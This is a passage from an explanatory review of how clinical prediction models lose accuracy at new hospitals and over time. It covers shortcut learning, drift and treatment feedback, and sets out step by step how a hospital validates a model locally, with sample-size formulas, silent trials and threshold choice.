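The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network appeared to perform on patients from those two hospitals, while its results in Indiana were lower than when the two hospitals had equal rates of the diagnosis. This experiment is stronger evidence than the apparent fall from 0.931 to 0.815, most of which came from an inflated starting figure. The network behind that fall did at least as well in Indiana as within either of its training hospitals, and better there than the two networks that were each trained on a single hospital.

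Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the results there are imprecise, and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The hospitals also labelled their images differently. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which probably raised the share of its images labelled positive.

Training on a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays of ward patients from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the ward patients (41% versus 33%). The researchers noticed the difference in equipment only after looking through the images.

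In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the disease in its training data but is not part of the disease. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, a neural network detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on the scanner and the priority of the X-ray request, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance.

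Researchers made similar mistakes with covid-19. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021) notes that for X-rays of people without covid-19, most published models used a collection from children aged one to five in Guangzhou, China. A network could do well on such data by telling children from adults. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) cites later work by DeGrave and colleagues, who showed that covid-19 networks could rely on such confounding features instead of signs of disease.

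*Mask of Truth* (2025) tested for shortcuts by training networks on images with the relevant region, such as the lungs, hidden. On outside data, these networks almost always had an AUROC close to 0.5, as one would expect if they had learned features specific to one dataset. But networks trained only on the relevant region often did almost as badly. For pneumonia and several other conditions, networks trained on complete images did best on outside data, though still well below their results on the original data. Removing the background therefore does not make a network reliable elsewhere, and some of the loss must have other causes.

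Differences in scanners and imaging protocols are one likely cause. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed three studies of CT scans and three of MRI, and linked the larger drops in specificity among the CT models to these differences. In one of the studies, a model trained on data from several hospitals lost only about 1.2% of its accuracy on outside data. Six studies are too few to show how often the loss would be that small.

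Recalibration can correct the average predicted risk of a model that relies on a shortcut, but the model will still rank patients using a feature that has no predictive value at the new hospital. Fixing this requires finding the misleading feature and retraining the model without it. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in the numerical summaries that neural networks make of medical images.

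### Dividing a performance drop among its causes

The causes usually occur together, so several research groups have tried to measure how much each contributes. The simplest method, which Gulati and colleagues applied to cardiovascular models, compares the observed AUROC with the AUROC that would result if the predicted risks were correct. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* calls the second figure the model-based c-statistic. For hospital B in the first example, both figures would be 0.57, so the whole fall from 0.77 would come from case mix.

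Researchers can still disagree about how much case mix contributes. Gulati and colleagues attributed about half of the fall in their models' AUROC to case mix, while Van Calster and colleagues, citing the same medians, attribute about a third. The method itself gives two thirds, because the median AUROC fell by 0.12, from 0.76 to 0.64, and the model-based median of 0.68 accounts for 0.08 of that. This share is approximate because medians do not add up exactly.

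*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a more general method that works with any measure of error. It compares the model's errors at the two hospitals on types of patient that are common at both. Any difference in those errors must come from a changed relation between predictors and outcome, and the method attributes the rest of the performance gap to the mix of patients. To find the common types, an analyst trains a second model to predict which hospital each patient came from, and gives the most weight to patients it cannot classify confidently.

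The result depends partly on how the analyst does the comparison. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of simple cases and 30% of complex ones at its original hospital, where 80% of cases are simple. At the new hospital, the error rates are 15% and 50%, and half of the cases are simple. The overall error rate rises from 14% to 32.5%.

| Method | Due to the mix of patients | Due to changed relations |
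|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first, then the error rates | 6 points | 12.5 points |
| Change the error rates first, then the mix | 10.5 points | 8 points |
| Compare on a shared mix, as Cai and colleagues do | 8.7 points | 9.8 points |

All three calculations are correct. They differ because the new hospital has more complex cases and the model also became much worse at complex cases, and there is no rule for deciding which cause explains the part of the loss that comes from both together. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the shared mix can reasonably be defined in several ways, though their conclusions changed little when they tried other definitions.

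Even a rough division of the performance loss between its causes can point to the right remedy. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) examines two models whose accuracy fell by similar amounts. The accuracy of a model predicting hospital readmission fell from 70% among general patients to 53% among patients with heart failure. Most of the fall came from differences in the mix of patients, above all in diagnoses of drug-related conditions and of mental or substance use disorders in remission. The accuracy of a model predicting whether people had health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the relation between predictors and outcome changed, especially for income. More training data from patients like those with heart failure might help the first model, while the second would need data from Louisiana to learn the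 new relation.

Average performance can also hide a large loss in a small group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that searches for subgroups above a minimum size, such as 5% of patients, in which performance has fallen by more than a set amount. It then tests whether a change in the patients or in their outcomes caused the loss.

Such explanations are hard to check on real hospitals because nobody knows the true causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) tested a method for finding them on intensive care records from a database of 208 American hospitals. Earlier work had found only small performance losses between these hospitals, so the researchers created an artificial difference by removing some of the older patients from the original data. The method correctly identified age as a cause, and adding training data to correct for it reduced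 the loss by 37%. The test does not show whether the method would find a cause that the researchers did not already know.

All these methods can use only recorded data. If patients at the new hospital are frailer and nobody records frailty, the analysis will show a changed relation between predictors and outcome, although the real difference is case mix. The methods also cannot compare the hospitals on types of patient that the original hospital never treated. Most need individual records from both hospitals, which a hospital that buys a commercial model is unlikely to have. The model-based c-statistic needs only the model's predicted risks for local patients, so any hospital that has these can calculate it.

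## Why does performance change after a model is put into use?

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients learns how well the model works at that time, but the measured performance can change afterwards for two reasons. The first is drift. Patients, treatments and record-keeping change over the years, so a model built on older data may fit new patients badly. The second is treatment feedback. Clinicians act on the predictions and so change the outcomes by which the hospital later judges the model, which can make a good model look inaccurate or a harmful one look accurate.

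### Drift over years of use

In most long-run studies, the predicted risks became inaccurate while the model still ranked patients about as well as before. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function in hospital patients. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested the models on the next nine years. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but all seven models began to overestimate risk. Van Calster and colleagues report that the frequency of the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same years. If nothing else had changed, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have had a true risk of about 17% by the end.

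The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found a similar pattern in models predicting death within 30 days of admission, except that a regression with penalised weights drifted about as little as the random forest. The choice of method can therefore slow the drift, but no method prevented it.

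EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients had become older, and surgeons may have been more willing to operate on risky cases because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUROC showed no downward trend. By the end, a hospital with average mortality would have appeared to have only 37% of its expected deaths. EuroSCORE's successor appeared in 2012, about 13 years after the original (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*).

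Errors of this kind are often simple to correct, even when many associations between patient characteristics and outcomes have changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* covers intensive care units in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between the earlier and later years. Yet when a model was tested on later patients, its discrimination held, its calibration slope stayed near 1, and only its intercept shifted. The changes had partly cancelled out, so updating the baseline risk would have corrected most of the error.

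A fall in outcome frequency lowers the PPV as well. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that estimates the chance that a veteran in primary care will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. They used data on 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. The AUROC was stable, but among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The score identified about 48% of events at both the start and the end. The PPV fell because events became rarer, dropping from 3.8% to 3.0% of veterans, while the agency's cut-off still selected the top tenth.

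This matters because the agency measures the quality of its care partly by how many high-risk veterans receive a palliative care visit. Among those who received one, the share who neither entered hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69% in two years. Kolla and colleagues linked the change to the covid-19 pandemic and found no significant drift before 2019. But the event rate had already fallen to 3.1% for outcomes counted up to March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached American hospitals, so something else probably contributed.

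The pandemic had more sudden effects elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model jumped in early 2020, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. Michigan's own hospital paused the alerts that April after nurses complained that there were too many.

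Some changes in record-keeping outlast the event that caused them. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examines models that predict death around the time of surgery. The types of operation and the severity of patients' illnesses changed abruptly in the first wave and had almost returned to normal after the second. But anaesthetists had begun to record the ASA score, a standard scale of ill health, more carefully, and they continued to do so. New coding rules can similarly change how many patients are counted as having the outcome, even if the patients are no different.

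In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict on arrival whether an emergency patient would be admitted. They used 133,814 visits to a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then ran the model on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Staff never saw the predictions, so treatment feedback could not have caused any change in the model's performance.

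| | 2016–2017 | 2018–2023, never retrained | 2018–2023, retrained every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| Average gap between predicted and observed risk | 1.2 points | 4.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Average error in beds needed per day | 0.04 | 7.4 | 4.0 |

The unchanged model's AUROC rose while its forecasts of beds became much worse, so a manager who looked only at the AUROC would have thought the model was improving. The figures for 2016–2017 come from the training period, so they probably make the later decline look larger than it was. Retraining every three months worked no better than retraining every six months.

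Some models keep performing well over time. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* follows a model that predicts blood culture results through a year of changing covid-19 rules. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.78 and its calibration was stable, although its training data contained no covid-19 patients. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained only on Hong Kong patients from 2008 predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on patients from 2017. This comparison covers only discrimination, the measure least likely to drift.

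### How successful treatment makes a model look worse

Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate without extra care. Of the other 900, 20 deteriorate. Staff treat everyone the model flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of the 40.

| | Without extra treatment | With extra treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
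| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% (40 of 60) | 50% (20 of 40) |
| Specificity | 94% | 92% |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 98% | 98% |

The model flags the same patients in both columns, and its true PPV is 40%. An analyst with only the hospital's records sees the second column and may conclude that the model has become less accurate or overestimates risk. If the treatment had saved all 40 patients, the measured PPV and sensitivity would both be zero.

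In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated in two ways how much a model's measured performance changes when staff act on its alerts. They first took a published model of patient deterioration with an AUROC of 0.86 and altered the patients' records to include such responses. Where the model had flagged an untreated patient, they added a treatment with a set probability, and the treatment prevented the bad outcome with another set probability. As both probabilities rose towards 1, the measured AUROC fell to 0.24, although the model's scores had not changed. An AUROC below 0.5 means that patients with high scores tended to do better than patients with low ones, which is what a hospital would hope to achieve.

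The second simulation had a million patients and 100 clinicians who relied on the alerts to different degrees. When the alerts raised the proportion of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and the measured PPV about 65% too low, in relative terms. A true sensitivity of 60% would therefore appear as 36%, and a true PPV of 40% as 14%. These errors are probably larger than most hospitals would see, because few real treatments work as well as the simulated one, which lowered the log-odds of the outcome by 10 on average and so removed almost all the risk for most patients.

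The share of unflagged patients who stay well does not change in the example. Ansari and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the model affects care only through its alerts. That condition fails if staff watch patients less closely because the model has not flagged them.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is, if alerts prompt staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that help define sepsis, or to look harder for delirium in flagged patients. These errors could have affected the live tests in Houston and at Mount Sinai Morningside.

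### How a harmful model can look accurate

Treatment feedback is more dangerous when a hospital uses a model to decide who should go without treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a low chance of survival and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who benefited most from the treatment.

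Some illustrative numbers show what happens to the AUROC. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind.

| | Slow-growing tumours, alive at six months | Fast-growing tumours, alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. A committee that reviewed only the AUROC would approve the new policy.

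The formal result assumes a simplified setting in which the model uses one predictor with two values, such as fast or slow growth. Before adopting the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Care therefore changes for only one group, so the direction of the change in AUROC shows whether that group did better or worse. Whether a rise or a fall indicates improvement depends on the earlier policy and on the outcome that the model predicts.

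| Predicted outcome, and who gets treatment | Earlier policy | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival; patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Deterioration; patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Deterioration; patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

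The last row is closest to a ward alert that prompts a new kind of care. If the care works, the AUROC should fall. Real hospitals rarely fit any row exactly, because they already treat some patients and not others, and their models use many predictors. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to later work. They offer the table for reviewing models that hospitals adopted without proper evaluation, and do not recommend it for judging new ones. In their numerical experiments, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effect.

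Checking calibration would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, and only 20% do after the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a broader result. If a model predicts a 40% survival rate for a group and is right both before and after the hospital starts using it, the group's survival has not changed. Either the hospital treats the group as it did before, or the change in treatment made no difference to survival. They conclude that a model with good calibration before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

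That conclusion holds only for the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients whom it did not help, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but the patients would have avoided the side effects. The proof also assumes exact calibration and no drift. In practice, a calibration check could miss a small benefit, and drift could hide a larger one. Still, if an alert is meant to prevent deterioration and the predictions remain accurate among flagged patients, the alert is probably preventing very little.

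### What retraining does to a model in use

Retraining improved the model in Perth, where nobody had acted on its predictions. Once clinicians act on a model's alerts, the data used to retrain it include the effects of those alerts.

In the example of the 100 flagged patients, the hospital's records now show that 20% of such patients deteriorate, so a retrained model predicts a 20% risk for them. If the alert threshold is 30%, the model stops flagging them, staff stop giving the extra treatment, and 40 of every 100 deteriorate again. After the next retraining, the predicted risk returns to 40% and the alerts resume. The 20% was an accurate estimate of the risk for patients who receive an alert and treatment, but the hospital used it to decide whether patients needed an alert and treatment.

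Errors of this kind show up in later records because untreated patients deteriorate, but errors can stay hidden when a model leads doctors to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example about ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The treatment is scarce and risky, so doctors offer it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model built on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors therefore stop offering them ECMO, and more of them die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO might have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the records cannot show this because none of them receives it.

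Adding treatment as a predictor does not reliably solve the problem. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model would then raise the predicted risk of treated patients while the treatment lowers their true risk.

Retrained models also lag behind changes in the data. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model built on all five years of data predicts the average risk for the middle of the period, which is too low by the end. This may be one reason the bed forecasts in Perth kept getting worse, though more slowly, even with retraining. Each new version of the model used all the earlier data, so recent changes had limited influence.

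### Which changes show that a model is failing

Drift and treatment feedback can produce the same performance figures. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while the models and their thresholds stayed the same.

| Model | How staff received the prediction | AUROC before use, and after six months | Calibration slope before use, and after six months |
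|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | List of patients to escalate | 0.82, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | Live alert | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatients | Shown during review, no alert | 0.84, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | Shown with the radiology report | 0.86, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.89 |

Calibration worsened in all four models, and Kopanitsa linked this mainly to input data that were missing or arrived late. Changes in patient demographics contributed little. But the calibration slope fell most for the two models that prompted staff to act, a pattern that successful treatment of high-risk patients would also produce. The share of patients who deteriorated stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which counts against a large preventive effect. Kopanitsa accepts that the alerts may have altered the outcomes, and four models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

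Comparing flagged and unflagged patients can help show whether PPV fell because of care prompted by the score or because the outcome became less common overall. Such care lowers the outcome rate only among flagged patients, while an overall fall affects both groups. In the published figures for the veterans' score, the event rate fell between the first and last years by about 22% among flagged veterans and about 21% among the rest. Care prompted by the score can therefore explain very little of the fall in PPV, unless unflagged veterans received similar care.

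| Change after a model goes into use | How to read it |
|---|---|
| PPV, sensitivity or AUROC falls, and fewer flagged patients than predicted have the outcome | Could be failure or successful treatment |
| Outcomes become rarer among flagged and unflagged patients alike | Drift in outcome frequency; ranking may be intact, but predicted risks and thresholds need review |
| Outcomes become more common among unflagged patients | A problem: either the model is missing more cases or staff have reduced care for patients with low scores |
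| More flagged patients than predicted have the outcome | A problem, unless the alerts have led staff to record more cases |
| Performance falls while the model runs silently | A real loss of accuracy, if the test method is the same |
| More inputs are missing or late | A fault in the data supply, whatever the outcomes show |
| AUROC stays the same or rises | Not enough to show that patients are benefiting |

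These interpretations assume that the hospital has enough cases to rule out chance. They also depend on how the hospital uses the model. When an alert prompts extra care, a falling PPV may mean that the care is preventing the outcome. When a low score leads doctors to withhold treatment, the AUROC may improve while patients do worse, so the hospital needs to track survival among patients who no longer receive the treatment.

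## What does a local validation consist of, step by step?

A local validation tests a model on a hospital's own patients, ideally before anyone acts on its predictions, because treatment prompted by a prediction can change the outcome and distort the result. The hospital decides what the model is for, chooses an outcome definition, connects the model to its records, runs it without showing clinicians the output, and compares the predictions with the patients' outcomes. Mass General Brigham tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model before considering whether to use it, and the study by Dutta and colleagues illustrates most of these steps.

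### Step 1: Fix the decision, the patients and the moment of prediction

A prediction is useful only if it can change what someone does, so the hospital should begin by writing down the decision the model will inform, such as "A rapid response nurse will examine any ward patient within 30 minutes of their score reaching the threshold." This determines which patients belong in the test (ward patients, not emergency visits), what a false alert leads to (an unnecessary nurse visit), and when an alert comes too late (after the ward doctor has started treatment).

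The test should include the patients who would receive scores in practice. Mass General Brigham included adults who came through the emergency department or were admitted directly. It left out visits that began in endoscopy, direct psychiatric admissions, emergency patients transferred straight to the maternity unit, and 8,995 stays of less than an hour. It kept emergency visits that ended without admission but also reported them separately, so readers can see how the model performed on admitted patients alone.

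The model's inputs must be available at the moment of prediction. Riley and colleagues, in their guide to external validation, give the example of a model used before surgery to predict death within 28 days of the operation. It cannot use measurements from the operation itself. Later data are easy to include by mistake when testing on stored records, which contain everything staff ever entered. The test should therefore use the time when each value became available to the software, which can be hours after a nurse took the measurement.

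Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, recommend writing and publishing a protocol before the study begins. The sepsis studies show that a single model's AUROC can change by 0.1 or more with the choice of patients, outcome definition and cut-off time, so a team that makes these choices after seeing the results may unintentionally favour the ones that make the model look better.

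### Step 2: Choose the outcome definition and check it against charts

The test compares each prediction with the recorded outcome, so an error in the recorded outcome looks like an error by the model. Using the same outcome definition as other hospitals makes the results comparable. PROBAST, a tool for judging whether prediction studies are biased, includes useful checks on whether researchers applied the definition in the same way to every patient, did so without knowing the patient's predictor values, and kept the predictors out of the definition. Sepsis studies usually fail the last check because both the model and the definition use blood pressure and laboratory results. A hospital can rarely avoid this overlap and should expect it to make the model look somewhat better than it is.

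A computer applies the definition to thousands of records, and clinicians should then read a sample of the charts to check that it found the right patients. Mass General Brigham reviewed 35 randomly chosen records. A sample of this size can reveal a gross error, such as a query that reads the wrong laboratory field, but it is too small to measure the error rate. Even if all 35 records were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 8%. Only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so 35 records drawn from all encounters would include about one patient with sepsis.

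Sampling the two groups separately is more informative. Reviewers could read 50 charts that the definition counted as sepsis and 50 that it did not, choosing the second group from patients who had blood cultures or antibiotics, since errors are most likely there. The reviewers should not see the model's scores, and they should work in pairs because experts disagree. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. Disagreement among the experts who define an outcome limits how closely any model can match it.

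### Step 3: Map each input to the local records

Epic fixed the design and inputs for version 2, and Mass General Brigham's staff matched each input to the corresponding local field before training the model on their own data. Staff can easily make errors in this matching without noticing. For example, a hospital might store lactate results from the central laboratory in one field and results from bedside machines in another. If staff map only the first, the model receives no lactate value for many of the sickest patients but still produces a score.

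Two simple checks catch many of these errors. Staff can compare the values the model received with the charts of a few dozen patients. They can also compare each input's typical value, and the share of patients missing it, with the developer's figures. A median temperature of 98 instead of 37 means the temperatures are in Fahrenheit rather than Celsius.

The hospital also has to decide how the model should handle missing values. Mass General Brigham treated a missing entry for oxygen delivery as room air and did not fill in other missing values, because the model can handle them. Riley and colleagues advise testing the developer's own method for missing values if there is one. Collins and colleagues warn against dropping patients with incomplete records. Patients without blood tests are mostly less ill, so a validation that excluded them would cover a sicker group than the alerts will.

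### Step 4: Calculate how many patients the test needs

*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) suggests the older rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates the number of patients needed for the precision the researchers want.

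The simplest case is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio. The standard error (SE) of its natural logarithm is about

SE = √((1 − f) / (n × f))

where n is the number of patients and f is the outcome frequency. Rearranged, this gives the number of patients:

n = (1 − f) / (f × SE²)

Suppose 3% of patients develop sepsis and the model is right on average, so the true ratio is 1. The hospital wants a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.25. The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, so the standard error must be 0.223 / 1.96 = 0.114. The formula then gives about 2,500 patients, of whom 75 have sepsis. With this sample, the hospital could tell a model that is right on average from one that is wrong by more than about a quarter.

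| 95% interval if the true ratio is 1 | Patients needed at f = 3% | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 to 1.41 | about 1,060 | 32 |
| 0.80 to 1.25 | about 2,500 | 75 |
| 0.90 to 1.11 | about 12,400 | 373 |

For a rare outcome, 1 − f is close to 1, so the SE is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of patients with the outcome. Scoring patients more often does not reduce the SE, because 75 patients with sepsis are still only 75 cases if each is scored 100 times.

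Other measures can require more patients. At the same outcome frequency, the 2021 paper's formula for the AUROC gives about 2,600 patients if the hospital expects an AUROC of 0.80 and wants to estimate it to within 0.05. The calibration slope usually requires the most patients. For a model that predicts mechanical heart valve failure, which occurs in 1.8% of patients, Riley and colleagues calculated that researchers would need 909 patients for a fairly loose estimate of the O:E ratio, 4,252 for the AUROC, 6,443 for net benefit and 9,835 for the slope.

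Small samples can make a good model look bad. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, in which the model's predicted risks were exactly right. Where the model predicted a risk of 90%, the observed frequency of the outcome ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. For this model, where 43% of patients had the outcome, they recommend 949 patients, including 408 with the outcome, far more than either rule of thumb.

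A small hospital with 3,000 admissions a year and sepsis in 3% of them sees 90 cases annually, so it may find these numbers hard to reach. It would need ten months of data for an interval from 0.80 to 1.25 and more than four years for one from 0.90 to 1.11, by which time drift could have changed the result. The outcome definition also affects how long the test takes. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural hospitals) together recorded 102 cases in five and a half months under Sepsis-3, but only 19 under SEP-1.

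Such a hospital can run the model on several years of past records to get enough cases, then use a short silent trial to check that live scores match those calculated from stored data. It can also pool its records with those of similar hospitals, although a pooled average can hide a problem at one of them. If neither is possible, it should report the wide interval and conclude only whether the model is badly wrong. A hospital with a fixed number of records can also use the formulas in reverse to calculate how precise its estimates will be before it spends money on the analysis.

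### Step 5: Run the model silently

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data while clinicians work as usual without seeing its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe a lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in how AI tools reach patients. Silent trials can supply some of that evidence. Their advantages over a test on stored records are that the model gets the data as they arrive, with the usual delays and errors, and that nobody changes a patient's treatment because of a score.

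In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested a neural network they had trained on kidney ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 new kidney images at the same hospital, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

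The team first suspected a change in the patients. The new ones were younger, and the proportion with a blockage on the right side had changed. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the processed images as JPEGs first, the AUROC rose to 0.85. After they retrained the model on both sets of images, it reached 0.91 in another silent trial. If the team had accepted the first plausible explanation, it might have rebuilt or abandoned the model unnecessarily.

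Mass General Brigham's silent trial ran from 17 March to 31 August 2024. The software scored every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes and stored the results where clinicians could not see them. The hospitals had trained the model on patients from January to May 2023, so no visit was used for both training and testing. They did not change the model or its settings during the trial, so the results describe a single version. They calculated the AUROC weekly to look for drift and found none.

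A silent trial should measure more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists delays, missing data and the number of patients the model was not designed for as other things to measure. Kwong and colleagues also timed staff, who, without training, got a prediction in less than a minute.

Hospitals have no agreed standard to follow. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025 but no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC and PPV, but far fewer compared the model's outputs with what local clinicians had established about the patients. Without that comparison, a silent trial can't confirm that the predictions are right, only that the software runs.

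### Step 6: Measure discrimination and calibration

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures and recommended four items for every validation: the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. They preferred "proper" measures, meaning that no incorrect set of risks can score better, on average, than the correct one. Accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is not proper at most thresholds that matter to doctors. A model that never raises an alert is 97% accurate if 3% of patients have the outcome.

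A calibration plot shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. The curve of a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. The model overestimates risk where the curve runs below the diagonal and underestimates it where the curve runs above. A curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it has a slope of less than 1.

The part of the curve near the likely alert threshold matters most. A confidence band around the curve shows how much of any deviation could be due to chance. A histogram of predicted risks under the plot shows how many patients each part of the curve represents. Both axes should have the same scale, because stretching one can hide errors.

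Many published calibration plots show only about ten dots, each for a group of patients with similar predicted risks, and this can hide errors. Riley and colleagues give an example from their model of death after a heart attack, in which nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%. The plot therefore had no dots at higher predicted risks, where the model was most wrong. A smoothed curve fitted to all the individual patients revealed the error.

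The predictions and outcomes must also cover the same period. eCARTv5, for example, estimates the risk of deterioration within 24 hours. A plot of each patient's highest score against deterioration at any time during the stay would not show whether the 24-hour risks were correct.

### Step 7: Choose a threshold

The hospital can use the silent trial's stored scores to count how many alerts each possible threshold would have produced. Mass General Brigham reported results for thresholds that favoured sensitivity, favoured PPV, or balanced sensitivity against specificity. The balanced threshold was a score of 9, which 21.2% of encounters reached. That is about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis. If each assessment took ten minutes, the hospitals would need about 42 hours of staff time a day.

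Balancing sensitivity against specificity is a poor way to choose a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues point out that it gives the two percentages equal weight and implicitly sets the risk threshold at the outcome frequency. In Boston, that put the risk of a patient who only just reached the threshold at roughly 3%, so staff would assess about 33 such patients for each case of sepsis. The average for all patients above the threshold is lower, at 8.7, because it includes patients with much higher scores.

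Clinicians should instead decide, before the hospital sees the results, how many unnecessary assessments they would accept to find one true case. If they would accept nine, the threshold risk t is 10%. If the score is not a probability, as at Mass General Brigham, the hospital can use the observed frequencies from the silent trial to find the score at which about 10% of patients have the outcome.

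Net benefit measures whether a threshold is worth using:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

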